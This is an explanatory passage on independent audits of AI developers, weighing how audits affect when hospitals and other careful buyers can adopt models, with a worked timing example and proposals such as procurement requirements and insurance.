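Brundage and colleagues argue that too little outside scrutiny holds back the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences, and that audits would let customers adopt it with more confidence. A hospital that uses an AI model may have to justify its choice to patients, insurers or a court, which is easier if independent experts have examined the developer.

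Suppose a hospital needs 12 weeks to check a new model by itself, but only three if it can rely on an audit. If the audit delays the release by six weeks, the hospital can start using the model in week 9 instead of week 12. If the audit delays it by ten weeks, the hospital has to wait until week 13. The hospital gets to use the model sooner only if the delay is shorter than the nine weeks of checking that the audit saves.

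This argument works best for customers who check carefully before they buy. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot in five minutes saves no time when the developer has an audit, and the audit may delay their access to the model. Developers that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM, therefore have more to gain from audits. IBM had the highest score in the 2025 transparency index, but that doesn't show that openness helped it sell its models sooner. Nobody seems to have compared how quickly customers adopt audited and unaudited models.

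Brundage and colleagues propose giving customers more reason to ask for audits. Governments could require audits when they buy AI for health care or defence, and could make frontier companies carry insurance against AI risks. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to find out whether a developer is careful. But buyers may come to value an audit mainly as a defence in court. A hospital might then accept a superficial audit that protects it from blame without making its patients safer.

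Customers may also keep using an audited model after the developer releases a newer one. A hospital could stay with last year's version if it works well and auditors have examined it. The developer would have made that sale because it was accountable, but the hospital would not switch to the next model until it had also passed an audit.
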